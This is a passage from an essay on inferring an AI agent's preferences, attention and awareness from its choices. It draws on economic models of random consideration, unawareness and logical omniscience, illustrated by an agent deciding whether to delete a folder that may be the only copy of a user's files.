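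P(a | S) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b))

The product runs over every b in S that the agent prefers to a. If the agent considers none of the options, it takes a default action, which in the folder case is to leave the folder alone.

Suppose an agent prefers archiving to deletion but considers archiving in only 30% of runs and deletion in 90%. It archives in 30% of runs, deletes in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and does nothing in the remaining 7%. An observer who sees only these shares might think that the agent prefers deletion. Removing archiving raises deletion from 63% to 90%, but removing deletion leaves archiving at 30%, because the agent already archives whenever it considers archiving. Removing an option can increase the shares only of options that the agent likes less, so this asymmetry reveals the preference for archiving.

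Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies from enough menus uniquely determine both the ranking and the attention probabilities. A single menu is not enough, because different agents can produce the same frequencies. Consider an agent that prefers deletion and considers it in 63% of runs, and considers archiving in 81%. It deletes in 63% of runs, archives in 30% and does nothing in 7%. An agent that compares all three options every time and follows the softmax rule with α = 1 produces the same frequencies if it values deletion at about 2.2, archiving at 1.5 and doing nothing at 0.

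| | Random consideration, prefers archiving | Random consideration, prefers deleting | Softmax, compares everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletes, full menu | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| archives, full menu | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| deletes, without archiving | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| archives, without deleting | 30% | 81% | 81% |

Removing the option to delete distinguishes the first agent from the third, but removing the option to archive does not, even though the two have opposite preferences. Without deletion, the first agent usually leaves the disk full because it rarely thinks of archiving, while the third switches to archiving in most runs.

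The inference assumes that attention stays constant across menus. Manzini and Mariotti's model gives each option the same probability of consideration in every menu, so, as Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2024) point out, it cannot describe someone who looks more closely at shorter menus. If an agent that can no longer delete thinks harder about its remaining options, its rate of archiving may rise from 30% to 81% even though it preferred archiving all along.

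Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard*, tested the assumption of independent consideration on 12,297 choices made by 2,135 people recruited online. The experiment covered every possible menu and used three levels of difficulty, which varied how hard the options were to understand. Even after allowing for different preferences between people, they rejected the assumption at the low and medium levels, but not at the high one. They could not reject an alternative, logit attention, at any level. It gives each possible consideration set a weight and makes the chance of considering a set proportional to its weight, so some options can be more likely to be considered together.

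The usual assumption, that people compare every option but differ in their preferences, fitted the choices well at both the low and the high level of difficulty, but only with different preferences at each. The options and payments were the same, so there was no reason for preferences to change. With logit attention, the same preferences could explain behaviour at every level. The estimated share of people who might have done worse because they did not consider every option rose from 4% at the lowest difficulty to 24% at the highest. An observer who assumed that people compared every option would have mistaken a change in attention for a change in values, even though the model fitted well.

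### Assuming less about attention

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, ask what an observer can learn without committing to independent consideration or logit attention. Write μ(T | S) for the probability that the agent considers exactly the options in T when its menu is S. They assume only that removing an option outside T never makes T less likely:

μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S \ b) for every b in S but not in T.

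The attention filter is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1. Under the weaker condition, if removing b makes the agent take a less often, the agent prefers a to b. When the agent took a without considering b, its consideration set is still possible after b is removed, and the condition makes that set at least as likely as before. The drop must therefore come from runs in which the agent considered both options and took a. If removing b reduces how often the agent takes a from 50% to 15%, the agent must have chosen a over b in at least 35% of the original runs.

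In one of their examples, a shopper searches for three products on different devices and search engines. She likes c best, then a, then b, but often sees only the first one or two results. She takes a in 50% of searches when all three products are available, but in only 15% when b is not, because c then moves up into view. Under the weaker assumption, the observer correctly concludes that she prefers a to b, but learns nothing about c. Logit attention, a stronger assumption, also fits her choices and gives a complete ranking, but it wrongly ranks c last.

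The weaker assumption, that of the random attention model, often reveals nothing about an agent's ranking. When the agent that archives in 30% of runs and deletes in 63% loses one option, it never takes another less often, so the random attention model leaves every ranking possible. Manzini and Mariotti's model identifies the same agent's ranking and both attention probabilities.

Another approach, used by Barseghyan and colleagues in 2021, is to leave consideration sets unrestricted and allow them to depend on preferences. This usually gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single answer. A simple version of this approach, applied to the folder, shows why a range can be enough. Suppose an agent consistently deletes, and the observer knows only that it compared deletion with at least one other option. Even if that option was only leaving the folder alone, qL must be below 10.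 At q = 0.05, L could still be 100, the proper weight. But if the agent knows that q is 0.2, L must be below 50, so the agent gives the loss too little weight whichever alternative it considered. At that level of risk, an agent with the right values would prefer either alternative to deletion, so overlooking one of them would not lead it to delete.

### Making options better or worse

Researchers can't always remove options from a menu. Insurance companies, for example, rarely withdraw plans at random, but their prices change often. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how price changes can reveal which options people considered, even when the menu stays the same.

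If someone compares every plan, only the differences between plans affect their choice. A $100 rise in the price of their current plan should make them as likely to switch as a $100 fall in the price of every other plan. Someone who stays with their current plan without looking at the others may notice the rise but will miss the fall. A stronger response to the rise than to the fall is therefore a sign of inattention.

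The same holds for the folder. With α = 1, the agent that weighs the loss at 20 deletes in 73% of runs. This share falls to 27% if deletion becomes worse by 2, for example because it takes longer, and also if archiving and leaving both become better by 2. An agent that deletes out of routine, and looks for alternatives only when deletion seems unattractive, may react to the first change but will not notice the second.

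One of their models has people either keep a default or wake up and compare everything. Let m be the probability of waking up, which depends on the default's price k₀. P₀ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of ending up with the default and with option j, and kⱼ is the price of j. The model then implies that:

∂Pⱼ/∂k₀ − ∂P₀/∂kⱼ = Pⱼ × (∂m/∂k₀) / m

The left side compares how much more often people choose j when the default's price rises slightly with how much more often they choose the default when j's price rises slightly. The two increases are equal if everyone compares all the options. Any gap between them shows how fast attention grows, in proportion to its current level, as the default gets worse. If attention is constant, there is no gap, even when attention is low. To find the level of attention, an observer also needs a case where that level is known, such as a default so bad that everyone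 would pay attention. In a second model, each option has its own probability of being considered, which depends on that option's features.

Earlier studies often relied on something, such as advertising, that was supposed to affect attention but not preferences. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl doubt that advertising affects only attention. Their method lets prices and other features affect both attention and preferences, but it works only if one of the two models of attention is right. They also assume that anyone who considers an option sees all its relevant features. This assumption fails if an agent considers deleting the folder without realising that it may be the only copy.

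A laboratory experiment tested the method by having people choose from ten goods, only some of which were available each time. Without using the records of what was available, the method accurately recovered how often each good had been available and what people preferred. This supports the mathematics more than the psychology, because the experimenters, not the participants' own attention, limited the options.

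They then studied drug insurance under Medicare, the US programme that mainly covers older people, in which over 90% of members keep their plan each year. If members compare every plan and stay because switching is a nuisance, moving them automatically to a cheaper plan will achieve nothing, since they will opt out. If they stay because they aren't looking, the move could help them. Both explanations applied, and after allowing for inattention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated that moving everyone would bring almost no benefit on average, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring a large one.

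In these models, people may fail to consider an option because they don't notice it or because something the researcher cannot see prevents them from taking it. An AI agent that thinks it lacks permission to write to the archive drive would therefore look the same as one that never thought of archiving, although a developer would fix the two problems differently.

### Sampling an AI system

Some obstacles to studying people are smaller with language models. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, too many for one person to work through without getting tired or remembering earlier answers. A developer can start a model afresh for every run, so a thousand runs on each menu would give about a million independent choices by the same system. Cattaneo and colleagues designed their method for this kind of data, in which one decision-maker chooses repeatedly from changing menus.

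Each menu has to be run many times because even the agent that makes no error sometimes deletes the folder by chance. An observer who ran it once on each menu might see its choice change and wrongly apply the rule for attention filters. Even with a thousand runs on each menu, chance alone can produce differences of about 4 percentage points between shares near 30%, so only larger differences are good evidence of a real difference in behavior.

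Running the model more times gives more precise shares but doesn't reveal why its choices vary. The model may consider the same options every time and choose differently among them, or it may always pick the best option it thinks of but think of different options in different runs. Both kinds of variation can come from the same sampling process, because a word sampled early in the model's reasoning can determine whether archiving comes up. Reducing the randomness of sampling therefore doesn't isolate either one.

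The two sources can also be mixed. Suppose an agent with α = 1 and the right probabilities and values always considers deleting and leaving but thinks of archiving in only 28% of runs. It deletes in 73% of runs, as often as the agent that weighs the loss at 20. If the observer removes deletion from the menu, the first agent archives in about 28% of runs and the second in nearly all. Without that second menu, an observer could easily mistake the first agent's failure to think of archiving for carelessness about the user's files.

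A fall in an option's share is harder to explain as noise, because under the softmax rule removing one option can only make the others more likely. If an agent deletes less often once archiving is removed, and the difference is too large for chance, something other than noisy choice must be contributing. That may not be attention, since removing a line from a prompt can also change what the model infers about the task. It also moves the later options up the list, which matters if the model favours certain positions.

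### Tasks without a menu

All the methods that vary the menu need an observer who knows what is on it. Masatlioglu and colleagues treat a menu as a finite set that a third party can see. But an agent asked to free disk space gets no list of options. It could delete the folder, archive it, compress it, move it to cloud storage, look for something less valuable to delete, or ask the user. An agent with a command line can combine commands in too many ways for anyone to list.

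This makes it hard to take an option away. If the developer disables an archiving tool, the agent can copy the folder and delete the original. If the developer blocks the archive drive, the agent may use another one. It is also unclear what counts as one option. An observer who cares whether the files survive may treat copying the folder and compressing it onto another drive as the same option, but the agent may think of one and not the other. If the observer blocks copying and the agent then compresses the folder, the observer could record either a new choice or the same one.

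Listing the options in the prompt solves these problems by changing the task. The agent is much more likely to consider archiving if the prompt mentions it. Its answer then shows how it ranks archiving after a reminder, which is useful, but not whether it would have thought of archiving unprompted.

Comparing the two versions of the task could show how often an agent thinks of an option unprompted. Suppose an agent archives in 26% of runs when it has to think of its own options, and in 95% when the prompt lists all three. If listing archiving guarantees that the agent considers it and changes nothing else, the agent thinks of archiving unprompted in 0.26 / 0.95, or about 27%, of runs. In the case of advertising, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl doubt the assumption that nothing else changes. A model may read a listed option as a hint about what the user wants, and so archive more often. The estimate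 would then be too low, because some of the rise would come from a change in what the agent weighs.

A written menu also contains only the options the observer thought of. If asking the user isn't on the menu, an agent that would have asked has to choose something else, and the observer may mistake its second choice for its first.

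## Inferring which consequences were foreseen

An agent can consider an option and still not foresee what might follow from it. An agent values deletion at 10 instead of 5 if it never conceived that the copy might be the only one, or if it did not connect the facts. An agent that considered this possibility but is certain that a second copy exists also values deletion at 10, because it gives the loss zero probability.

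Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, contrasts unawareness with two kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, an agent can list every relevant possibility and assign each a probability. Under ambiguity, it can list the possibilities but struggles to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, the list is incomplete. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, adds that an agent may be unable to imagine the missing possibility, or may be able to imagine it but leave it out of the decision. A language model has almost certainly met the idea of a backup in its training text, so if it overlooks that a file is the only copy, its unawareness is probably of the second kind.

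Mentioning that the folder might be the only copy may be enough to make an unaware agent check. It would not change the belief of an agent certain that another copy exists, because that agent gives zero probability to the folder being the only copy, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

### Why one state space is not enough

Decision theorists usually describe uncertainty with a state space Ω, which lists the ways the world might be. An event is a set of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that such a space leaves no room for unawareness if a few plausible conditions hold. Write K(E) for the states in which the agent knows that E has happened, U(E) for the states in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ for "not". The conditions are:

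- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E. So U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. So KU(E) = ∅.
- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. So U(E) ⊆ UU(E).
- Necessitation: an agent knows whatever is true in every state. So K(Ω) = Ω.

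Schipper gives a one-line proof that these conditions conflict with unawareness:

U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Suppose the agent is unaware that the folder might be the only copy. AU introspection implies that it is also unaware of this unawareness. Plausibility then implies that it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware. But KU introspection makes "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware" true in every state, and necessitation implies that the agent knows everything that is true in every state. This is a contradiction, and the same argument applies to any other possibility, so the agent cannot be unaware of anything.

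Before this result, several economists had tried to represent unawareness by letting agents fail to notice their own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues use a Sherlock Holmes story to show the problem with this approach. A dog barks if a person breaks in, a cat howls if a strange dog does, and silence means that neither came. On a silent night, Watson draws no conclusion and still thinks all three cases are possible. He doesn't know that a person broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But if unawareness means having no knowledge of an event at any level, the model also implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which is absurd.

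Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the assumptions that every state in the model is a real possibility and that the set of states in which a fact holds determines whether the agent knows it. Together, these assumptions require the agent to understand the state space better than an unaware agent could.

Some later authors think that a single state space can still model unawareness. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that necessitation is the condition to revise, since unawareness violates it anyway. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that a standard space may be inadequate for only one of them. These objections concern how to model an unaware agent and do not settle how an observer could recognise one from its choices.

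### Richer and poorer descriptions

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) replaced the single space with a lattice of separate state spaces, ordered by how much each can describe. Two spaces are enough for the folder example. The richer one has two states, "another copy exists" and "this is the only copy". The poorer one has a single state, "the folder is on the disk", and cannot describe copies. Both states in the richer space project onto this one, which means that removing the detail about copies from either leaves "the folder is on the disk".

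An agent that uses the richer space values deletion at 10 in one state and −90 in the other, which gives an expected value of 5 at q = 0.05. An agent that uses the poorer space considers only one state, in which deletion is worth 10. Its probability that the folder is the only copy is undefined, because its space contains neither that event nor its opposite. An agent that is certain a second copy exists uses the richer space and assigns zero probability to the folder being the only copy.

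The lattice avoids the contradiction by changing what counts as a tautology. In a single space, "the folder either is or isn't the only copy" covers every state, so the agent must know it, but in the lattice the sentence is true only where the agent can express it. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) lists as a property of the model that an agent knows this tautology exactly when it is aware of the event, so the last step of the proof shows only that an unaware agent is unaware.

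If the folder might also be a link to live files elsewhere, there are two hazards and the lattice has four spaces. One space describes both hazards, one describes neither, and the other two describe one hazard each. One agent can then foresee only the first hazard while another foresees only the second.

### Three contracts

Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, uses the lattice to develop a behavioural test for unawareness. The test changes what an option yields if an event E happens and keeps the rest of the option fixed. If no such change affects the agent's preferences, E is null for that agent. Schipper proves that an agent is unaware of E exactly when both E and its negation, ¬E, are null for the agent.

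An agent that is unaware of E evaluates its options in a space that contains neither E nor ¬E, so changing an option's payoff in either event does not affect that option's expected utility. An agent that is aware of E assigns E and ¬E probabilities that sum to 1, so at least one of the two events has positive probability. If the agent also prefers some payoffs to others, and ranks them the same way in every state it considers possible, a large enough change to an option's payoff in an event with positive probability will change the agent's choice.

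Schipper's example is a buyer who may be unaware that a firm could face a costly lawsuit. Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit, so the firm is worth 80 with a lawsuit and 100 without. Under contract 2 the seller bears it, and the firm is worth 100 either way. Under contract 3 the seller also bears it, but the buyer pays the seller 20 if there is no lawsuit, which makes the firm worth 100 with a lawsuit and 80 without. A buyer who isn't thinking about lawsuits sees a firm worth 100 in all three. If utility is equal to money, the buyer's valuations are:

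| The buyer | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| puts the lawsuit at 5% | 99 | 100 | 81 |
| is certain there will be no lawsuit | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| is certain there will be a lawsuit | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| has never thought of a lawsuit | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A buyer who is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 may give the lawsuit a probability of zero or may never have thought of it. Contract 3 distinguishes these cases, because a buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit expects to pay the 20 under it. An aware buyer would be indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 only if certain that the lawsuit will happen. No aware buyer can be certain of both, so only a buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit can be indifferent among all three contracts.

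An observer can still describe the unaware buyer by merging all the spaces into one and giving probability zero to every state outside the buyer's own space. Schipper proves that this predicts exactly the same choices. But it assigns zero to both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", and nobody could reason with such beliefs, so these probabilities don't describe what the buyer thinks.

### Unaware or indifferent

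A buyer who doesn't care about 20 dollars is also indifferent among the three contracts. Schipper's theorem excludes this case by assumption. In an experiment, the observer has to check for this indifference to money by attaching the same payoff to an event that the agent is certainly aware of.

Suppose the agent chooses between versions of the folder task that differ only in how they award points, and that each point is worth 1 to an agent that cares about points. The standard version has no penalty. A second version deducts 2 points if the folder is the only copy, a third deducts 2 points if another copy exists, and a control version deducts 2 points if a fair coin lands heads. The table shows how often each agent would choose each penalised version over the standard one under the softmax rule with α = 1, assuming it knows the terms.

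| The agent | Penalty if only copy | Penalty if another copy | Penalty if heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| puts q at 0.05 | 48% | 13% | 27% |
| is certain of another copy | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| never conceived of an only copy | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| does not care about points | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The coin separates the last two agents. An agent that ignores points whether or not the folder is the only copy must ignore them altogether, so it will ignore the coin penalty too.

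The observer also needs to test the negation, because an agent that puts q at 0.05 and one that has never thought about copies differ by only two percentage points in the first column, which is hard to detect even with a thousand runs. For an aware agent, the two expected folder penalties always add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. Whatever its q, such an agent takes the version with the larger expected penalty in at most 27% of runs.

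### When the offer creates awareness

An agent that reads "2 points off if this is the only copy" learns that the folder might be the only copy. Schipper acknowledges that an observer may end the agent's unawareness by running the experiment meant to measure it. The buyer in his example can stay unaware because the clause is somewhere in many pages of legal documents.

If the clause is hidden, a buyer who knows that lawsuits happen may not have read who pays for them. That buyer also has no reason to prefer one contract to another, so the observer would mistake ignorance of the terms for unawareness of the event. Putting the coin penalty on the same pages would show whether the agent reads them, but an agent that reads about the coin will probably also read about the copies.

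The problem is worse if awareness adapts to the available options. Dietrich suggests that an agent may start thinking about a coin toss because one of its options depends on the toss, and he regards this as a reasonable requirement of rationality. If an agent always adapts like this, no bet described to it could reveal unawareness. For agents that don't adapt, Dietrich suggests assuming either that they ignore an option whose terms they cannot represent or that they mistake it for a simpler one.

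Sometimes the observer can still detect that awareness has changed. Suppose the agent first chooses to delete the folder rather than archive it, because it values deletion at 10 and archiving at 8. The observer then offers deletion with a paid service that restores the files if the folder was the only copy. The fee lowers this option's value to 7. Reading the offer makes the agent realize that the folder might be the only copy, to which it gives a probability of 0.05. It now prefers archiving to insured deletion (8 against 7), and insured deletion to plain deletion (7 against 5). Together with its first choice, these preferences form a cycle.

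According to Schipper, a cycle of this kind can happen only once for each discovery. If the observer offers the first choice again, the agent archives. Without further assumptions, the cycle doesn't show that the agent had missed an event, let alone which one. An agent that initially puts q at 0.01 also deletes at first (9 against 8). If it then takes the offer as a sign of greater danger and raises q to 0.05, it goes through the same cycle.

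Another obstacle, according to Schipper, is that people can't forget on demand. An experimenter can mention events one at a time and test the theory as a person's awareness grows, but can't return the person to an earlier stage and then mention something else. A developer can do this with a language model by starting a new run. The prompt could mention the missing copy in some runs, the link to live files in others, and both or neither in the rest. A new run restores the original prompt but not necessarily the original awareness, because the model may sometimes think of either hazard unprompted. Mentioning a consequence can also change the model's estimate of how likely it is, as with the warnings that Wang and colleagues gave their agents.

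### Beliefs after a discovery

A test may make the agent aware of something new, so the observer needs to know how the agent's beliefs will change. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out states and the agent divides their probability among the rest. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes the opposite process, in which the agent discovers new states and has to assign them probability. In this theory, the agent reduces the probability of every old state by the same proportion, so their relative likelihoods stay the same.

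Suppose the agent takes for granted that a second copy of the folder exists, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the copy being on the nightly backup and 0.2 to it being on a laptop. It then realises that there may be no second copy and assigns that possibility 0.05. The other two probabilities shrink to 0.76 and 0.19, still in a ratio of four to one. If the agent later confirms that a copy exists, ordinary updating returns them to 0.8 and 0.2.

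The rule follows from the assumption that the discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks options that differ only in the old states. Before the discovery, the agent was indifferent between a bonus worth 1 if the copy is on the backup and a bonus worth 4 if it is on the laptop. It can stay indifferent only if the copy is still four times as likely to be on the backup as on the laptop.

Karni and Vierø apply the rule to new consequences, new options and new links between the two. One of their examples of a missing link comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, when doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease, but did not see that one could spread the other. In the theory, a person who is unaware of a link gives it a probability of zero,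 and discovering the link makes that probability positive. Unlike Bayes' rule, the theory can therefore describe how an agent that was certain of a second copy comes to accept that there may be none.

The theory does not determine how probable the new event becomes, and the folder decision depends on that probability. The agent archives if it assigns the missing copy a probability of 0.05, but keeps deleting if it assigns 0.01. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply the initial probabilities either, and that an observer can measure the new ones from choices made after the discovery. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know in advance whether a warning will work.

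Dietrich allows utilities to change as well. He derives three rules from six conditions on preferences:

- Utilities of outcomes that the agent already conceived of change from u to a·u + b, with a above zero.
- Probabilities of events that it already conceived of change in proportion.
- Enough probabilities never change, and these represent objective risks.

The first rule preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities of old outcomes. If three old outcomes are worth 10, 8 and 0, the gap between the top two stays a quarter of the gap between the lower two. The rule does not limit the utility of a new outcome. Suppose an unaware agent deletes folders with only one outcome in mind, "the folder is gone", and then discovers that the files may either survive elsewhere or be lost. Its earlier deletions, however many, are no evidence of how much it would mind losing the files. The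 observer can learn this only from choices the agent makes once it is aware.

### Objections to proportional updating

Proportional updating is less plausible when the agent starts to describe an old event in more detail. Karni and Vierø contrast their theory with one that David Ahn and Haluk Ergin published in 2010, in which splitting an event into parts can change its total probability. Suppose the agent gives the backup a weight of 4 and the laptop a weight of 1, then divides each by the total to get probabilities of 80% and 20%. It then realises that the user has an office laptop and a home laptop, and gives each a weight of 0.8. The laptops' combined probability rises to about 29%, and the backup goes from 4 times as likely as the laptops to 2.5 times. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the two laptops would have to share the original 20%.

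Dietrich shows that splitting can also lower a probability. Someone who treats "war" between two countries as a single possibility may think it likely, then think it unlikely after noticing that one country would have to attack the other and that neither seems inclined to. His proportional rule permits this because it applies only to events that the agent conceives of in the same way before and after the change. All three theories preserve the ratios between the probabilities of events that the agent does not split. The total probability of the event that it does split can change in Ahn and Ergin's theory and in Dietrich's, but not in Karni and Vierø's.

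An agent also often gains evidence at the same time as it becomes aware of a new possibility. If it learns that a copy might be missing by reading a settings file that excludes the folder from the nightly backup, the backup should lose nearly all its probability, but the laptop should not. Schipper makes a related point about knowledge, that a person who becomes aware of something may have gained other information at the same time. A defender of proportional updating can split the change into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of the possibility and then updates on the evidence. But an observer usually sees only the combined result, so an unequal change in the old probabilities is weak evidence against the rule.

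### Agents that expect surprises

So far the unaware agent has acted as if its list of consequences were complete. A more cautious agent may suspect that something is missing without knowing what. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, represent this suspicion with an extra consequence, "none of the above". In their example, two medicines can each succeed or fail, which gives four possible states. If each medicine can also have an unforeseen effect, there are nine. The agent assigns probabilities to the extra states and a utility to the unknown consequence, which is low if the agent fears the unknown and high if it finds the unknown exciting.

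Such an agent can avoid the deletion without considering that it might be deleting an only copy. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1 to deletion having an effect it hasn't imagined, values that effect at −15, and expects no surprises from archiving. Deletion is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, so the agent archives. A second agent that assigns the same probability but values the unimagined effect at 0 calculates that deletion is worth 9, so it deletes. Neither agent foresaw the loss, and they differ only in how bad they consider an unimagined effect. So a deletion by an agent that didn't foresee the loss may still partly reflect its values.

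The folder choice alone can't separate how likely the agent thinks a surprise is from how much it fears one. An agent that assigns a surprise a probability of 0.25 and a value of 0 also values deletion at 7.5. The observer can help separate the two with a bet, offering the agent a known bonus if something outside its list happens. Both sides can check afterwards whether it did. The offer doesn't name the consequence, but it may still prompt the agent to search for one.

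Making one discovery can change how many more an agent expects. Karni and Vierø point out that finding unsuspected regions of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had thought to ask. An agent that learns about the missing copy may feel that its list is now complete, or may start to doubt its other assumptions. If it starts to doubt them, its later caution about other folders would come partly from suspecting that it has overlooked more than it thought, and an observer could mistake that caution for greater concern about the files.

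Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, argues that agents may also expect different surprises from different actions. A person might expect pleasant surprises from using AI in radiology and terrible ones from using it in warfare. An observer who assumes that all unknown consequences have the same utility may then judge a rational agent irrational. Bets cannot fully distinguish these expectations, because an observer can verify that something unforeseen happened but not whether the agent had expected it to be terrible or a minor inconvenience. An agent that fears surprises from deleting files but not from compressing them may therefore look inconsistent to an observer who allows for only one kind of surprise.

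## Agents that do not draw every conclusion from what they know

The agent that did not connect the facts had the information it needed to foresee the loss. Suppose one project file lists a server as the only source of the folder's automatic backups, and another records that the user has retired that server. Together the files imply that the backups have stopped. The user may have made a copy by hand, so the probability that the folder is the only copy is still q = 0.05. The agent answers correctly if the user asks where the backups come from or what happened to the server. But when the user tells it to free disk space, it assumes the folder has a working backup and deletes it.

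This differs from unawareness, because the agent can conceive of a missing backup and would see at once that it matters. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz lists similar ordinary cases, such as miscounting one's change and complaining that it is wrong, or making a stupid move at chess. He stresses that the behaviour is the data, while the degrees of belief behind it are theoretical. An observer needs a theory to infer the beliefs from the behaviour, and the standard theory doesn't allow for such cases.

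### Why the standard model implies omniscience

In the standard model, a state is a complete and consistent description of how the world might be, and an agent knows whatever is true in every state it considers possible. The agent has read both files, so in all of those states the backups need the server and the server is gone. Because each state is consistent, the backups have also stopped in all of them, so the agent knows that they have stopped. The same argument applies to any conclusion that follows from what the agent knows, however remote, so the agent is logically omniscient.

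The probability axioms also require an agent that is certain of some facts to be certain of everything that follows from them, because p(A) ≤ p(B) whenever A implies B. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that the output of any program that eventually stops can be proved in arithmetic, so an agent with coherent probabilities must already be certain of that output, even if running the program would take more computing power than anyone has.

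*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) gives an example of how failing to draw a conclusion can affect a choice. A person can take $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit is not 1. A logically omniscient person would know that the box holds $200, so an observer who assumes omniscience and sees her take the $100 must conclude that she prefers less money to more. A more natural explanation is that she couldn't work out the digit and didn't want to risk getting nothing.

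An observer can make the same mistake with the folder agent. If the agent deletes more often than it archives, an observer who assumes the agent is omniscient will conclude that L is below 40 and report an error in the agent's values, even though the agent may give the loss its full weight of 100.

### Worlds that could not exist

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka noted in 1975 that anyone who models belief with states must either treat the agent as logically omniscient or let some states be inconsistent. He called these inconsistent states impossible possible worlds, because they are logically impossible but the agent treats them as possible. In the folder agent's impossible world, the backups need the server, the server is gone, and the backups still run.

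Let w be the probability that the agent gives to this world. Deleting the folder is harmless there, so its expected utility is:

EU(delete) = 10 − (1 − w) × 0.05 × 100 = 5 + 5w

At w = 0 the agent has drawn the conclusion and values deletion at 5. At w = 1 it has missed the conclusion entirely and values deletion at 10. Archiving is worth 8, so the agent prefers deletion when w is above 0.6.

Lipman warns against simply adding every impossible world to the standard theory. If a person can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, the observer needs at least 100,000 states, only one of which is truly possible, and must assume that the person can rank all the bets those states allow. Some of the added worlds are also strange, such as one where multiplication works as usual but 200 times 1 is not 200. The standard theory also relies on what people would prefer after learning that some event had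 happened, but nobody has sensible preferences about three envelopes after learning that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

He solves this by starting with the possible states and the usual options, and deriving the impossible worlds from the agent's preferences, as economists derive utilities and probabilities. If she takes the $100, the description of her must include a world in which the box is empty.

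That last step assumes that she wants more money. Without an assumption about values, the observer can explain the same choices by different combinations of probability and utility. An agent with w = 0.8 and L = 100 values deletion at 9, and so does an agent that has drawn the conclusion but weighs the loss at 20, so both delete in 73% of runs at α = 1.

New information can distinguish the two agents. Lipman treats logically equivalent statements as different pieces of information, so he can ask how preferences change when an agent receives one of them. Suppose the user tells both agents that the folder's backups have stopped. An omniscient agent would learn nothing from this. The agent with w = 0.8 now deletes in 5% of runs, while the agent that weighs the loss at 20 deletes as often as before. Any such test requires the agents to believe what they are told and not take it as a hint to be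 careful.

### Information available for one task and not another

Impossible worlds don't explain the agent's ability to answer questions about the server. They also set no limit on what an agent can miss. A theory that permits any inconsistency allows an agent to think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny, which someone who understands the word "and" shouldn't think.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that an agent with one set of probabilities can't respect every obvious implication without also respecting some that are far from obvious. To respect an implication, the agent must treat the conclusion as at least as probable as the statement that implies it. Many long proofs consist entirely of obvious steps, so an agent that respects each step must treat the last statement as at least as probable as the first, even when the implication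 from first to last is far from obvious.

One solution they think is worth investigating is to give the agent more than one set of probabilities. In their example, two people are trying to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt", can spell it, and would say yes if asked whether it ends in those letters, but only one of them fills in the blanks. The other has the information available when writing an essay or answering the question, but not when solving the puzzle.

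Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which pairs each condition in which she might choose with the probabilities available to her in that condition. She is rational if she maximises expected utility by the probabilities in the current row. The folder agent might have one row for answering questions about the server, which gives a high probability that the server is gone, and another for freeing disk space, which gives a high probability that the backups run. Deleting is the best choice by the probabilities in the second row.

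On this account, whether the agent believes something depends on the table as a whole. The struggling puzzler believes that "dreamt" ends in MT, even though the row she is using gives that a low probability. So a correct answer in an interview is evidence that the agent has the information, but weaker evidence that the information was available to it while it was deleting.

By thinking, an agent can make information available in more parts of the table. In another example, someone offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see that at a glance. He attends to one part at a time, which makes a little more logical information available to him at each step, and he eventually declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat each decision about what to attend to next as a further choice that maximises expected utility.

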